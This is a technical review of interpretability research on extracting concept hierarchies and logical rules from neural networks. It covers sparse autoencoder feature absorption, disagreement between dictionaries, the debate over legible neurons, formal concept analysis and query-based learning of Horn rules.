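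Superposition is only one possible reason a concept is spread over many units. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives three others, including features that are perpendicular but do not line up with the neurons. For example, concepts along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) do not interfere, yet each concept uses both units. Someone who knows the directions can read both concepts perfectly, even though each unit mixes them. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that concepts interfere.

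Looking beyond single neurons has helped researchers interpret older image networks. They had found neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves, but the set had gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found additional curve detectors that fill some of these gaps, and also split some polysemantic neurons into features with a clearer meaning. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, another early image network, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand.

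### Splitting and absorption

Ideally, a sparse autoencoder should have one dictionary item for each concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A is for Absorption* using an unambiguous concept, the first letter of a word. They compared the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the small model Gemma 2 2B with linear probes trained on the same activations.

One dictionary with about 16,000 items had two items for the letter L, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter, which is an example of feature splitting. To detect splitting, a probe was trained on the single best item for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. An extra item counted as part of a split if it raised the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses in one number, by more than 0.03.

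Splitting causes only limited problems for an ontology, because an auditor can add the general concept by hand and write LowerL ⊑ StartsWithL and UpperL ⊑ StartsWithL. But the dictionary has no item for StartsWithL, so someone has to notice that the two items belong together. Stating that nothing else falls under the general concept again requires "or".

Feature absorption is a more serious problem. Chanin and colleagues showed it by training an autoencoder with four items on artificial activations built from four features, each a perpendicular direction in 50 dimensions. One feature was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, as "ambulance" occurs only with "vehicle". After this change, the common feature's item did not activate when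 the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's item had changed direction to represent both.

The penalty on active items causes this. Let v be the direction for vehicles and a a perpendicular direction for what distinguishes ambulances from other vehicles, so that an ambulance has the activation v + a. Two separate items can reconstruct it with coefficients of 1 each, which add up to 2. A single item with the direction (v + a)/√2 needs only one coefficient, √2 ≈ 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second incurs a smaller penalty. The vehicle item remains because reconstructing cars and buses still requires it, but it no longer responds to ambulances.

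Suppose an auditor has 1,000 pictures of vehicles, including 100 of ambulances, and the vehicle item is active only for the other 900. It detects 90% of the vehicles, a rate many people would accept. But if the auditor uses the vehicle and ambulance items to test Ambulance ⊑ Vehicle, this true subsumption looks false for all 100 ambulances, although the network may still represent them as vehicles. The data also seem to support Ambulance ⊓ Vehicle ⊑ ⊥, and adding that axiom to the camera ontology makes every ambulance a contradiction. A high overall detection rate does not rule out this error, because absorption concentrates the misses in the subclasses that the hierarchy is about.

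Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model. Item 6510 of one dictionary looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not activate on the word "short". Item 1085 responds to "short" in its various spellings. Its direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as item 6510's does, but on "short" it activates about five times as strongly as item 6510 usually does, which makes up the difference. When the researchers switched item 1085 off, the model's preference for S as the first letter dropped sharply. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the item, switching it off had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the general concept "starts with S" through an item that appears to represent only the word "short".

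Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. None of the dictionaries detected first letters as well as the linear probes did. The researchers think their measure underestimates absorption, since it only counts cases where the general items don't activate at all and one other item clearly dominates.

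As a precaution, auditors can test each subsumption with a probe for the general concept instead of its dictionary item. Chanin and colleagues also suggest that absorption could help recover hierarchies. When absorption occurs, the decoder reconstructs the general concept from the absorbing item, although the encoder does not activate the general item. This mismatch might point to a subclass, but they caution that it can have other causes.

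### Dictionaries that disagree

Experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) suggest that sparse autoencoders do not produce a canonical list of concepts, meaning one that is unique and complete, and whose concepts do not break down into simpler ones. Such a list would be a convenient vocabulary for an ontology if a large enough dictionary could provide it.

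"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 items. It then tests what happens when items from larger dictionaries are added to smaller ones. Some items improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction because they carried information it lacked. Others made reconstruction worse because the same information was now counted twice, and these could replace similar items in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 items in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". An auditor with only the smallest dictionary could not tell that such concepts were missing.

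Larger dictionaries have a different defect, in that many of their items are combinations of concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A six-item dictionary needs two items to describe a blue square, but a nine-item dictionary can have one for each coloured shape and needs only one, so the penalty favours it. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the item directions of a dictionary with 49,152 items. The second autoencoder had 2,304 items and used about four of them, on average, to describe each original item. These descriptions accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions.

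The item for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. These components are associations, although some of them could be read as defining Einstein as a famous German scientist. The item for rugby contains references to Ireland, and the one for the Android operating system contains Californian cities, but neither component is a category that the concept belongs to. An extraction method that turned such components into subsumptions would produce mostly false axioms and occasionally a true one.

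Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's initial weights. For one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with about 131,000 items shared only around 30% of their features. ReLU autoencoders with the usual penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK autoencoders.

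This is a problem for an audit, because other people should be able to check its findings. If 30% of items recur and each recurs independently of the others, both concepts in an axiom recur only 9% of the time. The auditor can publish the dictionary so that others can at least repeat the tests with the same items. The auditor can also train several dictionaries, with different sizes and seeds, and keep only the axioms that hold in most of them. This would discard some real concepts, because an item that appears in only one dictionary may be a rare concept that the others missed rather than an accident of training.

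### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Engels and colleagues discovered the circle of weekdays mentioned in Lee and colleagues' survey. In GPT-2, they found a group of dictionary items whose combined output traces this circle. In two larger models, they changed the activations along such circles and found evidence that the models use them to calculate with days and months, for example to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

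On a perfect circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. The direction for Monday then gives Monday a score of 1, Sunday and Tuesday 0.62, and every other day a negative score. At a threshold of 0.6, three days count as Monday. A threshold of 0.7 removes this error and gives the auditor seven mutually exclusive concepts, but these omit the order of the days, which the model uses in its calculations. A description logic can express this order with a relation, as in Monday ⊑ ∃nextDay.Tuesday, but a method that looks at one direction at a time provides no basis for proposing such a relation.

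Another contribution to the Transformer Circuits Thread treats features with several dimensions as a manageable complication. It considers it more important whether features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that two concepts together are represented by the sum of their vectors, and a longer vector represents more of the same concept. If features aren't linear in this sense, it says, "it's back to the drawing board".

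*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes cases where the hypothesis fails. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours at four different strengths, which undermines the use of a single threshold above which a concept counts as present. He also trained two vectors that each work well for one task, but whose sum steers the model towards an unrelated third task. This result undermines the assumption that one can combine two concepts by adding their directions. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to have these properties, the experiments do not show how often a network's own concepts behave this way.

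### The dispute over legible neurons

The view that concepts are patterns over many units long predates sparse autoencoders. Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that the units of a distributed network do not correspond to the concepts people use in words, and that symbolic rules describe such a network only approximately. In 1994 Sebastian Thrun extracted rules from distributed networks without interpreting their hidden units. His method gave every unit a range of values and worked out which ranges were compatible across the layers. It could then confirm or reject if-then rules about inputs and outputs.

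In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had been too pessimistic about single neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 and now thinks he misread it. In the best-known example, a car feature appeared to be spread over several dog neurons and stored there for later use, but he reports that no later part of the network uses that combination. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, he also argues that the neuron for cats and cars simply responds to a V shape that both share.

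Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with more recent improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new one. Smaller versions had neurons for coarser concepts, such as many kinds of car, instead of mixtures of unrelated ones. This is good evidence that limited space need not make neurons mix unrelated concepts. It is less useful to an auditor who has to examine a network with the old architecture. The V-shape explanation doesn't solve the labelling problem either, because a neuron for V shapes represents a single concept but not the concept of a car.

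For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, since they can have different roles. About 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Some of the difference comes from better tools and newer models, but some may come from how a job is defined. Cammarata says the figures depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single thing, and he advises against taking them as precise. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence. He regards this as natural growth, but an ontology would need at least two concepts to describe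 it.

A companion paper from Goodfire offers firmer evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised parts called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is an easy comparison, and a better test would use hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the neuron.

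*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. For each token, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a person could hardly check an ontology that needed 286,000 labels to explain a single token. Sparse circuits may still be possible for a particular task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders.

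A concept may be spread over many neurons even if the individual neurons are legible. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output, as well as at what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Yet they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, even though most of those neurons were related to the fact. They also describe a neuron that adds the word "John" both for John the Evangelist and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. This neuron has a single function when judged by its output, but an ontology that treated it as a class would group a person with a piece of software.

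Superposition may also persist in the residual stream, the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer and to which the neurons in this dispute add their outputs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in that stream, where space is tighter, but not in the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even with a perfect list of features, the narrow stream would create misleading connections between features that never interact in practice. An auditor who reads relations from a network's weights could mistake such a connection for an axiom.

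Other researchers have been skeptical of Cammarata's larger claim. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. These objections are about understanding whole networks, and building an ontology for a particular audit requires much less understanding.

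For this more modest purpose, neurons have an advantage over dictionaries because they are already part of the network. Two auditors who examine the same network will find the same neurons, though they may label them differently, whereas a dictionary depends on the size and seed chosen for the autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text without any training. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor could therefore search the neurons for unexpected concepts, as with a dictionary, and then train a probe for each concept that matters.

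## Building a class hierarchy or concept lattice from activations

Probes, dictionaries and neurons can give an auditor a list of concepts, but an ontology also needs the relations between them. An auditor could test each possible subsumption by checking whether every input with one concept also has the other, but 1,000 concepts would require 999,000 tests. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to derive the whole structure at once, either as a tree, where each concept has one direct parent, or as a lattice, where it can have several.

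### Clustering concepts into a tree

Keser and colleagues build a tree from the bottom up in four steps. They use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar activations. This lets them get an activation for a concept by typing its name, without collecting pictures.

1. Choose the leaf concepts at the bottom of the tree, and run a short text for each through the network, such as "a photo of a dog". The resulting activation is the concept's embedding.
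2. Merge the two leaves whose embeddings are closest into a cluster. Go on merging the closest clusters until only one is left.
3. Average the embeddings of the leaves in each cluster. The average is the embedding of a parent concept.
4. Name the parent. Collect terms related to its leaves from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge, embed these terms too, and pick the closest.

Suppose the leaves are ambulance at (4, 1), fire engine at (4, 2) and dog at (0, 5). Ambulance and fire engine are closest together, so they merge first, and their parent is at the midpoint, (4, 1.5). If "emergency vehicle" is at (3.8, 1.7) and "siren" is at (4.1, 1.4), the parent is named "siren" because that term is nearer, and the tree puts ambulances under sirens. This can happen because Keser and colleagues accept any term that ConceptNet links to a leaf by "is a", "has a", "part of", "has property"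 or "made of". They chose this broad set so that the tree could reflect whatever the network had learned, including a grouping of cats and dogs as things found indoors. An auditor who wants subsumptions has to check that each link in the tree means "is a".

The method rests on four assumptions:

- **Text-to-image alignment:** a text description of a concept has about the same embedding as pictures of it.
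- **Existence of embeddings:** the chosen layer has a good embedding for every leaf concept.
- **Concentric distribution:** subconcepts lie around their parent, so the average of the children is a fair estimate of the parent.
- **Semantic interpolatability:** a point close to two embeddings, or between them, also corresponds to some concept.

Keser and colleagues acknowledge that the third assumption does not hold in general and that the fourth is very strong. The first is doubtful even for CLIP, where they found texts and pictures in separate regions of activation space. The third assumption also makes each parent depend on which leaves the auditor chooses. If most of the vehicles on the list are emergency vehicles, the average for "vehicle" will lie close to the emergency vehicles.

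Clustering always produces a tree, even from random vectors, so the tree needs to be tested. Keser and colleagues tested it by classifying the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as car, truck, cat and frog. Each picture starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly moves to the child with the closest embedding until it reaches a leaf. They compared this with direct classification, which assigns each picture to the closest leaf. The table gives the accuracy of both methods for three versions of CLIP. The last two columns come from a separate test that added the names of parent concepts to the text for each leaf.

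| CLIP version | Direct | Through the extracted tree | Direct, with WordNet parents | Direct, with GPT-4 parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The largest version, ViT-L/14, loses little accuracy when it classifies through the tree. Accuracy also depends on the wording of the texts, and with the bare class name instead of "a photo of a …", it was only 0.46 through ResNet-50's tree. That tree first separates vehicles from the rest and then checks for "meat". Keser and colleagues chose the distance measures that worked best without cross-validating them, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

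The tree's fidelity is how often it gives the same answers as the network. The paper estimates it by dividing the tree's accuracy by that of direct classification, which gives 0.97 for ViT-L/14. This ratio, which the paper describes as only a proxy, compares overall accuracies rather than individual answers. Two classifiers with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.92 might agree on only 87% of the pictures if they make mistakes on different ones. For ResNet-50 the ratio is also 0.97, but the agreement could be as low as 36%. An auditor should count matching answers instead, which takes no extra labels.

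### Different ontology or unfamiliar wording?

The separate test starts from a tree that people would accept. Keser and colleagues took an existing tree for the ten classes and named its inner nodes in two ways, with WordNet, a database of English words that people have arranged by meaning, and with GPT-4. They then added the names of each leaf's ancestors to its text, so that "cat" might become "animal, pet, cat". If CLIP groups the classes in the same way, adding these names should not lower its accuracy. ViT-L/14's accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.52 with the WordNet names and to 0.54 with the GPT-4 names.

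Keser and colleagues conclude that the network's knowledge conflicts with parts of these ontologies or does not include them. The wording of the text inputs is a simpler explanation. CLIP mostly misclassified the leaves that had technical parents such as "non-mammalian vertebrate", and it learned from photo captions, which rarely describe a frog that way. An unfamiliar phrase could move the text's embedding away from the frog pictures regardless of how the network groups animals. Sibling classes also receive the same extra words, which makes their texts more similar and the classes harder to tell apart.

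To distinguish these explanations, one could replace the technical terms with everyday ones, or add false parents of similar length, such as "vehicle, frog". If false parents lower accuracy no more than true ones do, the test is not measuring agreement with an ontology. Another control is to add the parents that the clustering itself found. Keser and colleagues report that this makes no difference, but their accuracies for it are identical to those for classification through the tree, so it is unclear whether they ran this control. For now, the drop in accuracy shows that CLIP handles these phrases badly, but it is weak evidence that CLIP has a different hierarchy.

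### Formal concept analysis

In a tree, each item has only one direct parent, so a sparrow can't be grouped both with bats as a flying animal and with penguins as a feathered one. Formal concept analysis, which Rudolf Wille introduced in 1982, allows both groupings. It starts from a table, called a formal context, that records which objects have which attributes.

For a set of objects A, let A′ be the set of attributes that every object in A has. For a set of attributes B, let B′ be the set of objects that have every attribute in B. A formal concept is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A. This means the objects in A share exactly the attributes in B, and no other object has them all. One concept is below another if its objects are a subset of the other's. Under this order, the concepts form a lattice, in which any two have a meet (the most general concept below both) and a join (the most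 specific concept above both).

Suppose two probes give the following scores:

| | Flies | Feathers |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Penguin | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Bat | 0.85 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the sparrow has both attributes, the penguin only feathers and the bat only flight. This gives four formal concepts:

| Objects | Attributes they share |
|---|---|
| Sparrow, penguin, bat | None |
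| Sparrow, bat | Flies |
| Sparrow, penguin | Feathers |
| Sparrow | Flies, feathers |

The meet of the concepts "flying things" and "feathered things" contains only the sparrow, and their join contains all three animals. Neither attribute implies the other, because the penguin has feathers but doesn't fly, and the bat flies but has no feathers.

With a threshold of 0.25, the penguin counts as flying, and only two concepts remain. One contains all three animals and the attribute "flies", and the other contains the sparrow and the penguin with both attributes. Everything with feathers in this table also flies, so the auditor would extract the false axiom Feathered ⊑ Flies. A high threshold can also produce a false rule. At 0.87, the bat no longer counts as flying, and the table supports the rule that everything that flies has feathers.

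The choice of objects also affects which implications the lattice contains. Without the penguin, the table would support Feathered ⊑ Flies even at 0.5. An implication read from a lattice is only guaranteed to hold for the objects in the table, whereas an axiom is supposed to hold for every object.

### Filling the table from a language model

Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, built such tables from BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. To find out which animals can fly, for example, one can give BERT the sentence "The … is an animal that can fly" and record the probability of each animal's name in the gap. They used three phrasings for each kind of table and took either the average or the highest of the three probabilities. They then took logarithms, rescaled the whole table to between 0 and 1, and applied a threshold, which worked best at about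 0.6.

The method does not need a predefined list of classes. From a table of 165 regions and 45 languages, it produced a concept for regions where people speak both German and French, including Switzerland, Belgium and Luxembourg. Formal concepts have no names, so someone has to name them afterwards.

Xiong and Staab tested whether the tables listed each object under the right concepts. The best F1 scores were 0.71 for regions and languages, 0.65 for 354 animals and 25 behaviours, and 0.61 for diseases and symptoms. The last result required BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical texts. A simpler method, which compares the model's activations for a region and a language, scored at most 0.23 on the region and language table.

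These scores reflect many errors, some of which may come from using probability as a measure of truth. Common words tend to be more probable than rare ones in any sentence, so "dog" could get a higher probability than "kestrel" as an animal that can fly. The lattice also describes what BERT predicts rather than how it represents the concepts.

### Regions in activation space

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, fills the table from activations instead. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold that divide activation space into two half-spaces, and the attribute is present in one of them. Xiong represents a concept as the region where the half-spaces of all its attributes overlap. Adding an attribute can shrink this region but not enlarge it. If eagles have all the attributes of birds and also hunt, the region for eagles lies inside the region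 for birds. One concept therefore subsumes another when its region contains the other's.

Xiong proves that thresholded directions always produce a complete lattice. Any table of yes and no answers produces one, even if the answers are random, so the result reveals little about language models. Xiong notes in the proof that the result is standard once the table is fixed. It leaves open the more interesting question of whether the lattice from a real model matches a sensible hierarchy. Xiong also notes that raising the threshold removes entries from the table and typically makes the lattice coarser. In the sparrow example, however, raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 makes the lattice finer, so the effect is hard to predict.

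Since real attributes do not separate perfectly, Xiong measures subsumption by degrees:

inclusion(A ⊑ B) = [φ(b₁)σ(a₁) + … + φ(bₖ)σ(aₖ)] / [φ(b₁) + … + φ(bₖ)]

Here a₁ to aₖ are the average projections of concept A onto the k attribute directions, and b₁ to bₖ are those of B. Both lists are first rescaled to unit length. σ is the function used in a linear probe, and φ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B, so A is included in B to the extent that it has those attributes.

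With only the attributes "feathers" and "hunts", let eagle be (0.8, 0.6) and bird be (0.96, −0.28). "Every eagle is a bird" scores 0.68 and "every bird is an eagle" scores 0.59, so the correct direction scores higher. But "every bird is a bird" scores only 0.63, less than the 0.68 for "every eagle is a bird", although every concept should be fully included in itself. The rescaling also keeps all scores between 0.27 and 0.73. The formula can rank candidate subsumptions, but someone has to choose a cut-off before any become axioms.

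Xiong tested the method on three language models, using five parts of WordNet. The table shows the F1 scores, in percent, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. "Attributes" is how well directions and thresholds recover the object–attribute table, and "subsumption" is how well the inclusion score recovers WordNet's hierarchy.

| Domain | Objects | Number of attributes | F1, attributes | F1, subsumption | F1, subsumption by random scores |
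|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5 | 77.1 | 47.3 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4 | 70.4 | 47.6 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1 | 75.4 | 33.3 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 50.2 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 49.8 |

The activations clearly contain information about the hierarchy, but the method's output is far from an ontology that a reasoner could use. The random baseline's scores suggest that about half of the tested pairs were true subsumptions, although these are much rarer among all possible pairs of animals. Suppose the method accepts 78% of true pairs and 22% of false ones, which would roughly fit the results for animals. If one pair in 100 is true, only about 3.5% of the accepted pairs would be correct.

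WordNet does not list attributes, so Xiong had OpenAI's GPT-4o propose them and fill in the table, and treated its answers as correct. The attribute scores therefore measure how well one language model's activations agree with another model's answers. A mistake that both models learned from similar texts would count as a success. The subsumption scores are better evidence because people wrote WordNet's hierarchy, but the directions used to compute them still depend on GPT-4o's labels.

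The names of the objects may also help. Xiong represents each object by averaging activations over all the words in its name and over its synonyms. The synonyms for German shepherd include "German shepherd dog" and "German police dog", so the model might place it near dogs just because they contain the word "dog". A test restricted to names that do not contain the parent's name would rule this out.

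Meets and joins are harder to get right. By definition, the meet of two concepts must have the attributes of both, and the join should keep only the attributes they share. Xiong scores each attribute by taking the smaller of the two projections for a meet and the larger for a join, which looks reversed. If dogs bark and cats do not, taking the smaller value removes barking, which is what the join should do because it generalises the two concepts.

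Xiong took 200 random pairs of concepts from each domain and ranked possible meets and joins for each pair. The method ranked the correct answers higher than two simpler methods did. Its joins for eagle and falcon include "raptor" and "bird", which are good answers, but its joins for cat and lion include "whiskers", a part of both animals. Its meets for eagle and falcon include "hawk" and "osprey", but a meet should contain only things that are both eagles and falcons, and there are none. The method seems to have found neighbours of the two concepts. An auditor could not use such a meet to check whether two classes exclude each other.

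### Neurons as attributes

Neurons can also serve as attributes, which avoids having to label anything in advance. In *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, Hirth and Hanika (2022) did this for the last hidden layer of image networks. Each neuron gives two attributes, one for activations above a threshold and one for the rest. They described each class in the same way, using the weights that connect the neurons to its output. They then assigned each image to the class whose attributes are most similar.

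Hirth and Hanika measured fidelity answer by answer, as the share of 100,000 pictures for which this method and the network choose the same class. They did so before and after applying thresholds:

| Network | Fidelity with exact values | Fidelity with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152V2 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| VGG16 | 0.945 | 0.552 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 0.985 | 0.957 |

For ResNet152V2, fidelity falls from nearly perfect to very low when thresholds are applied, although every class still has its own pattern of attributes. Hirth and Hanika attribute such failures to ReLU, whose outputs are never negative, so there is no obvious place to divide "on" from "off". EfficientNet-B7 uses a different activation function and does much better. The best results came from networks that use tanh, whose outputs run from −1 to 1 and divide naturally at zero. In tanh networks that recognise fruit and vegetables,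 fidelity with thresholds was 94% with 16 neurons and about 98% with 64 or more.

Even a faithful table can produce a lattice that is too large to read. For five fruit networks with 16 neurons in the last hidden layer, the lattices contained 126,487 to 134,100 concepts. With 32 neurons, they contained 3.5 to 3.8 million. Leaving out the "below the threshold" attributes reduced the 16-neuron lattices to between 5,200 and 6,573 concepts. An auditor can still query a large lattice by computer, or look at a small part of it. Hirth and Hanika did this for plums and cherries, which one of the networks could no longer distinguish after thresholding.

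They also linked neurons to colours and shapes to make the rules readable. Under one rule, a fruit is orange if three particular neurons are below their thresholds. This rule holds only about 54% of the time, so as an axiom it would be wrong for nearly half of the cases it covers.

### Subsumption as a right angle

A hierarchy might also be visible in the angles between concept vectors, without any attributes. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) study the vectors that a language model uses to score each possible next word. They show that, under their definition of a concept vector, the step from a general concept to a more specific one should be perpendicular to the general concept's vector. For example, if "animal" is (2, 0) and "mammal" is (2, 1.5), the step between them is (0, 1.5), which is perpendicular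 to "animal". Taking this step changes which animal the model is likely to mention, but not whether it mentions an animal. They found the predicted pattern for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and Llama 3 models.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, found the same right angles with random vectors from an untrained model, and argues that they are expected in a 2,048-dimensional space. To see how this can happen, suppose the word vectors all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Let the child concept contain three words and the parent contain those three plus three others. The dot product of the parent's vector with the child's is 3 × 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/6, and its dot product with itself is 6 × 1/36 = 1/6. Because these are equal, the vector from parent to child is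 perpendicular to the parent's vector, whatever the words mean.

Park agreed in his reply that an arbitrary child such as {dog, sandwich, running} produces a right angle with a parent that adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". As a better control, he estimated the vectors for parent and child from separate sets of words, so that shared words could no longer cause the effect. The right angles disappeared for the shuffled words but remained for the real ones. This suggests that the model's vectors reflect the meaning of the hierarchy, although the original comparison could not have shown it.

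The pattern may arise simply from how often words appear near one another. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a similar geometry from these frequencies and finds it in both word2vec, an older method for turning words into vectors, and large language models. Broad categories separate along the directions in which the vectors vary most, and finer ones along directions with less variation. This does not require exact right angles. An auditor who finds such a hierarchy learns something about the model's training text, but perhaps not much about how the model reasons.

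Measuring right angles is also better suited to checking a hierarchy than to finding one, because it requires knowing the concepts in advance. Park and colleagues' method covers only concepts whose names are a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) covers longer names, such as Babe Ruth under "baseball player", by learning a linear map from the child's activation in an earlier layer to the parent's in a later one.

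### Subsumption as shared bits

*Controlling Logical Collapse in LLMs via Algebraic Ontology Projection over F2* (Miyashita, 2026) reports that language models contain an algebraic structure from which one can read subsumptions exactly. The method trains a small network to turn each activation into a string of 2,048 bits. The network learns from 42 pairs of concepts, with 15 examples of "is a", 12 of "has a" and 15 of "is not". The method accepts that A is a B if at least 70% of B's bits are also present in A.

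The headline result is 93.33% accuracy on new pairs with Google's Gemma 2, or 14 correct answers out of 15. With so few pairs, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. Nine of the pairs are true subsumptions, so answering "yes" every time would score 60%. Miyashita describes the test concepts as unseen, but Animal, Rock, Mineral and Insect also appear in the training pairs.

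The result also depends on the prompt. Before presenting a concept, Miyashita instructs the model to focus on "is a" and "has a" relations and ignore colloquial meanings. Without this instruction, the same model got only 8 of the 15 pairs right. An ontology extracted this way would describe the model under one instruction, so an auditor would have to check whether it still holds under the instructions people actually use.

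Miyashita also first defines "A is a B" to mean that B has all of A's bits, but the test checks whether A has B's bits. The paper states that specific concepts have more bits than general ones, which fits the test and contradicts the definition. Mgnite's *Algebraic Ontology*, a post by Miyashita's company, lists corrections to an earlier version, including to the scoring formula and the size of the test set, which had been 11 pairs. After these changes, the accuracy for one of the smaller models rose from 45.45% to 86.67%. A larger test would take little work, since WordNet contains thousands of suitable pairs.

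## Learning logical rules by questioning the network

An auditor who can run a network but cannot see its activations can still learn rules from it by choosing inputs and recording the outputs. Dana Angluin introduced a standard model of this process, called exact learning, in the 1980s. It belongs to computational learning theory, which studies how many examples or questions a learning program needs.

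### A learner and a teacher

In exact learning, a program called the learner tries to identify an unknown target, such as a set of rules, by putting questions to a teacher. Ozaki (2021), in *On the Complexity of Learning Description Logic Ontologies*, defines the two main kinds:

- A **membership query** presents one example, and the teacher classifies it as positive or negative.
- An **equivalence query** presents the learner's whole hypothesis. The teacher either confirms that it matches the target or returns a counterexample, which is an example that the two classify differently.

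The teacher can be a human expert or a neural network. Suppose it is a language model, and each example describes an object by listing which of five features it has: vehicle, siren, priority, red and moving. An example is positive if the model classifies such an object as possible. The target, which the learner does not know, is the rule vehicle ∧ siren → priority, where ∧ means "and". The model therefore rejects only vehicles that have a siren but no priority.

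*Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) gives the steps of the classic algorithm for learning Horn rules, which Angluin and two co-authors published in 1992. The learner starts with no rules, so its hypothesis accepts every object. When a counterexample is an impossible object, the learner adds rules that exclude it. Each rule has the object's features on the left and either a feature the object lacks or ⊥ on the right. When a counterexample is a possible object, the learner deletes the rules that the object violates.

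| Counterexample | Model's answer | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| vehicle, siren, red | Impossible | vehicle ∧ siren ∧ red → priority; the same left side → moving; → ⊥ |
| vehicle, siren, red, priority | Possible | vehicle ∧ siren ∧ red → priority |
| vehicle, siren, moving | Impossible | vehicle ∧ siren → priority; the same left side → red; → moving; → ⊥ |
| vehicle, siren, priority | Possible | vehicle ∧ siren → priority |

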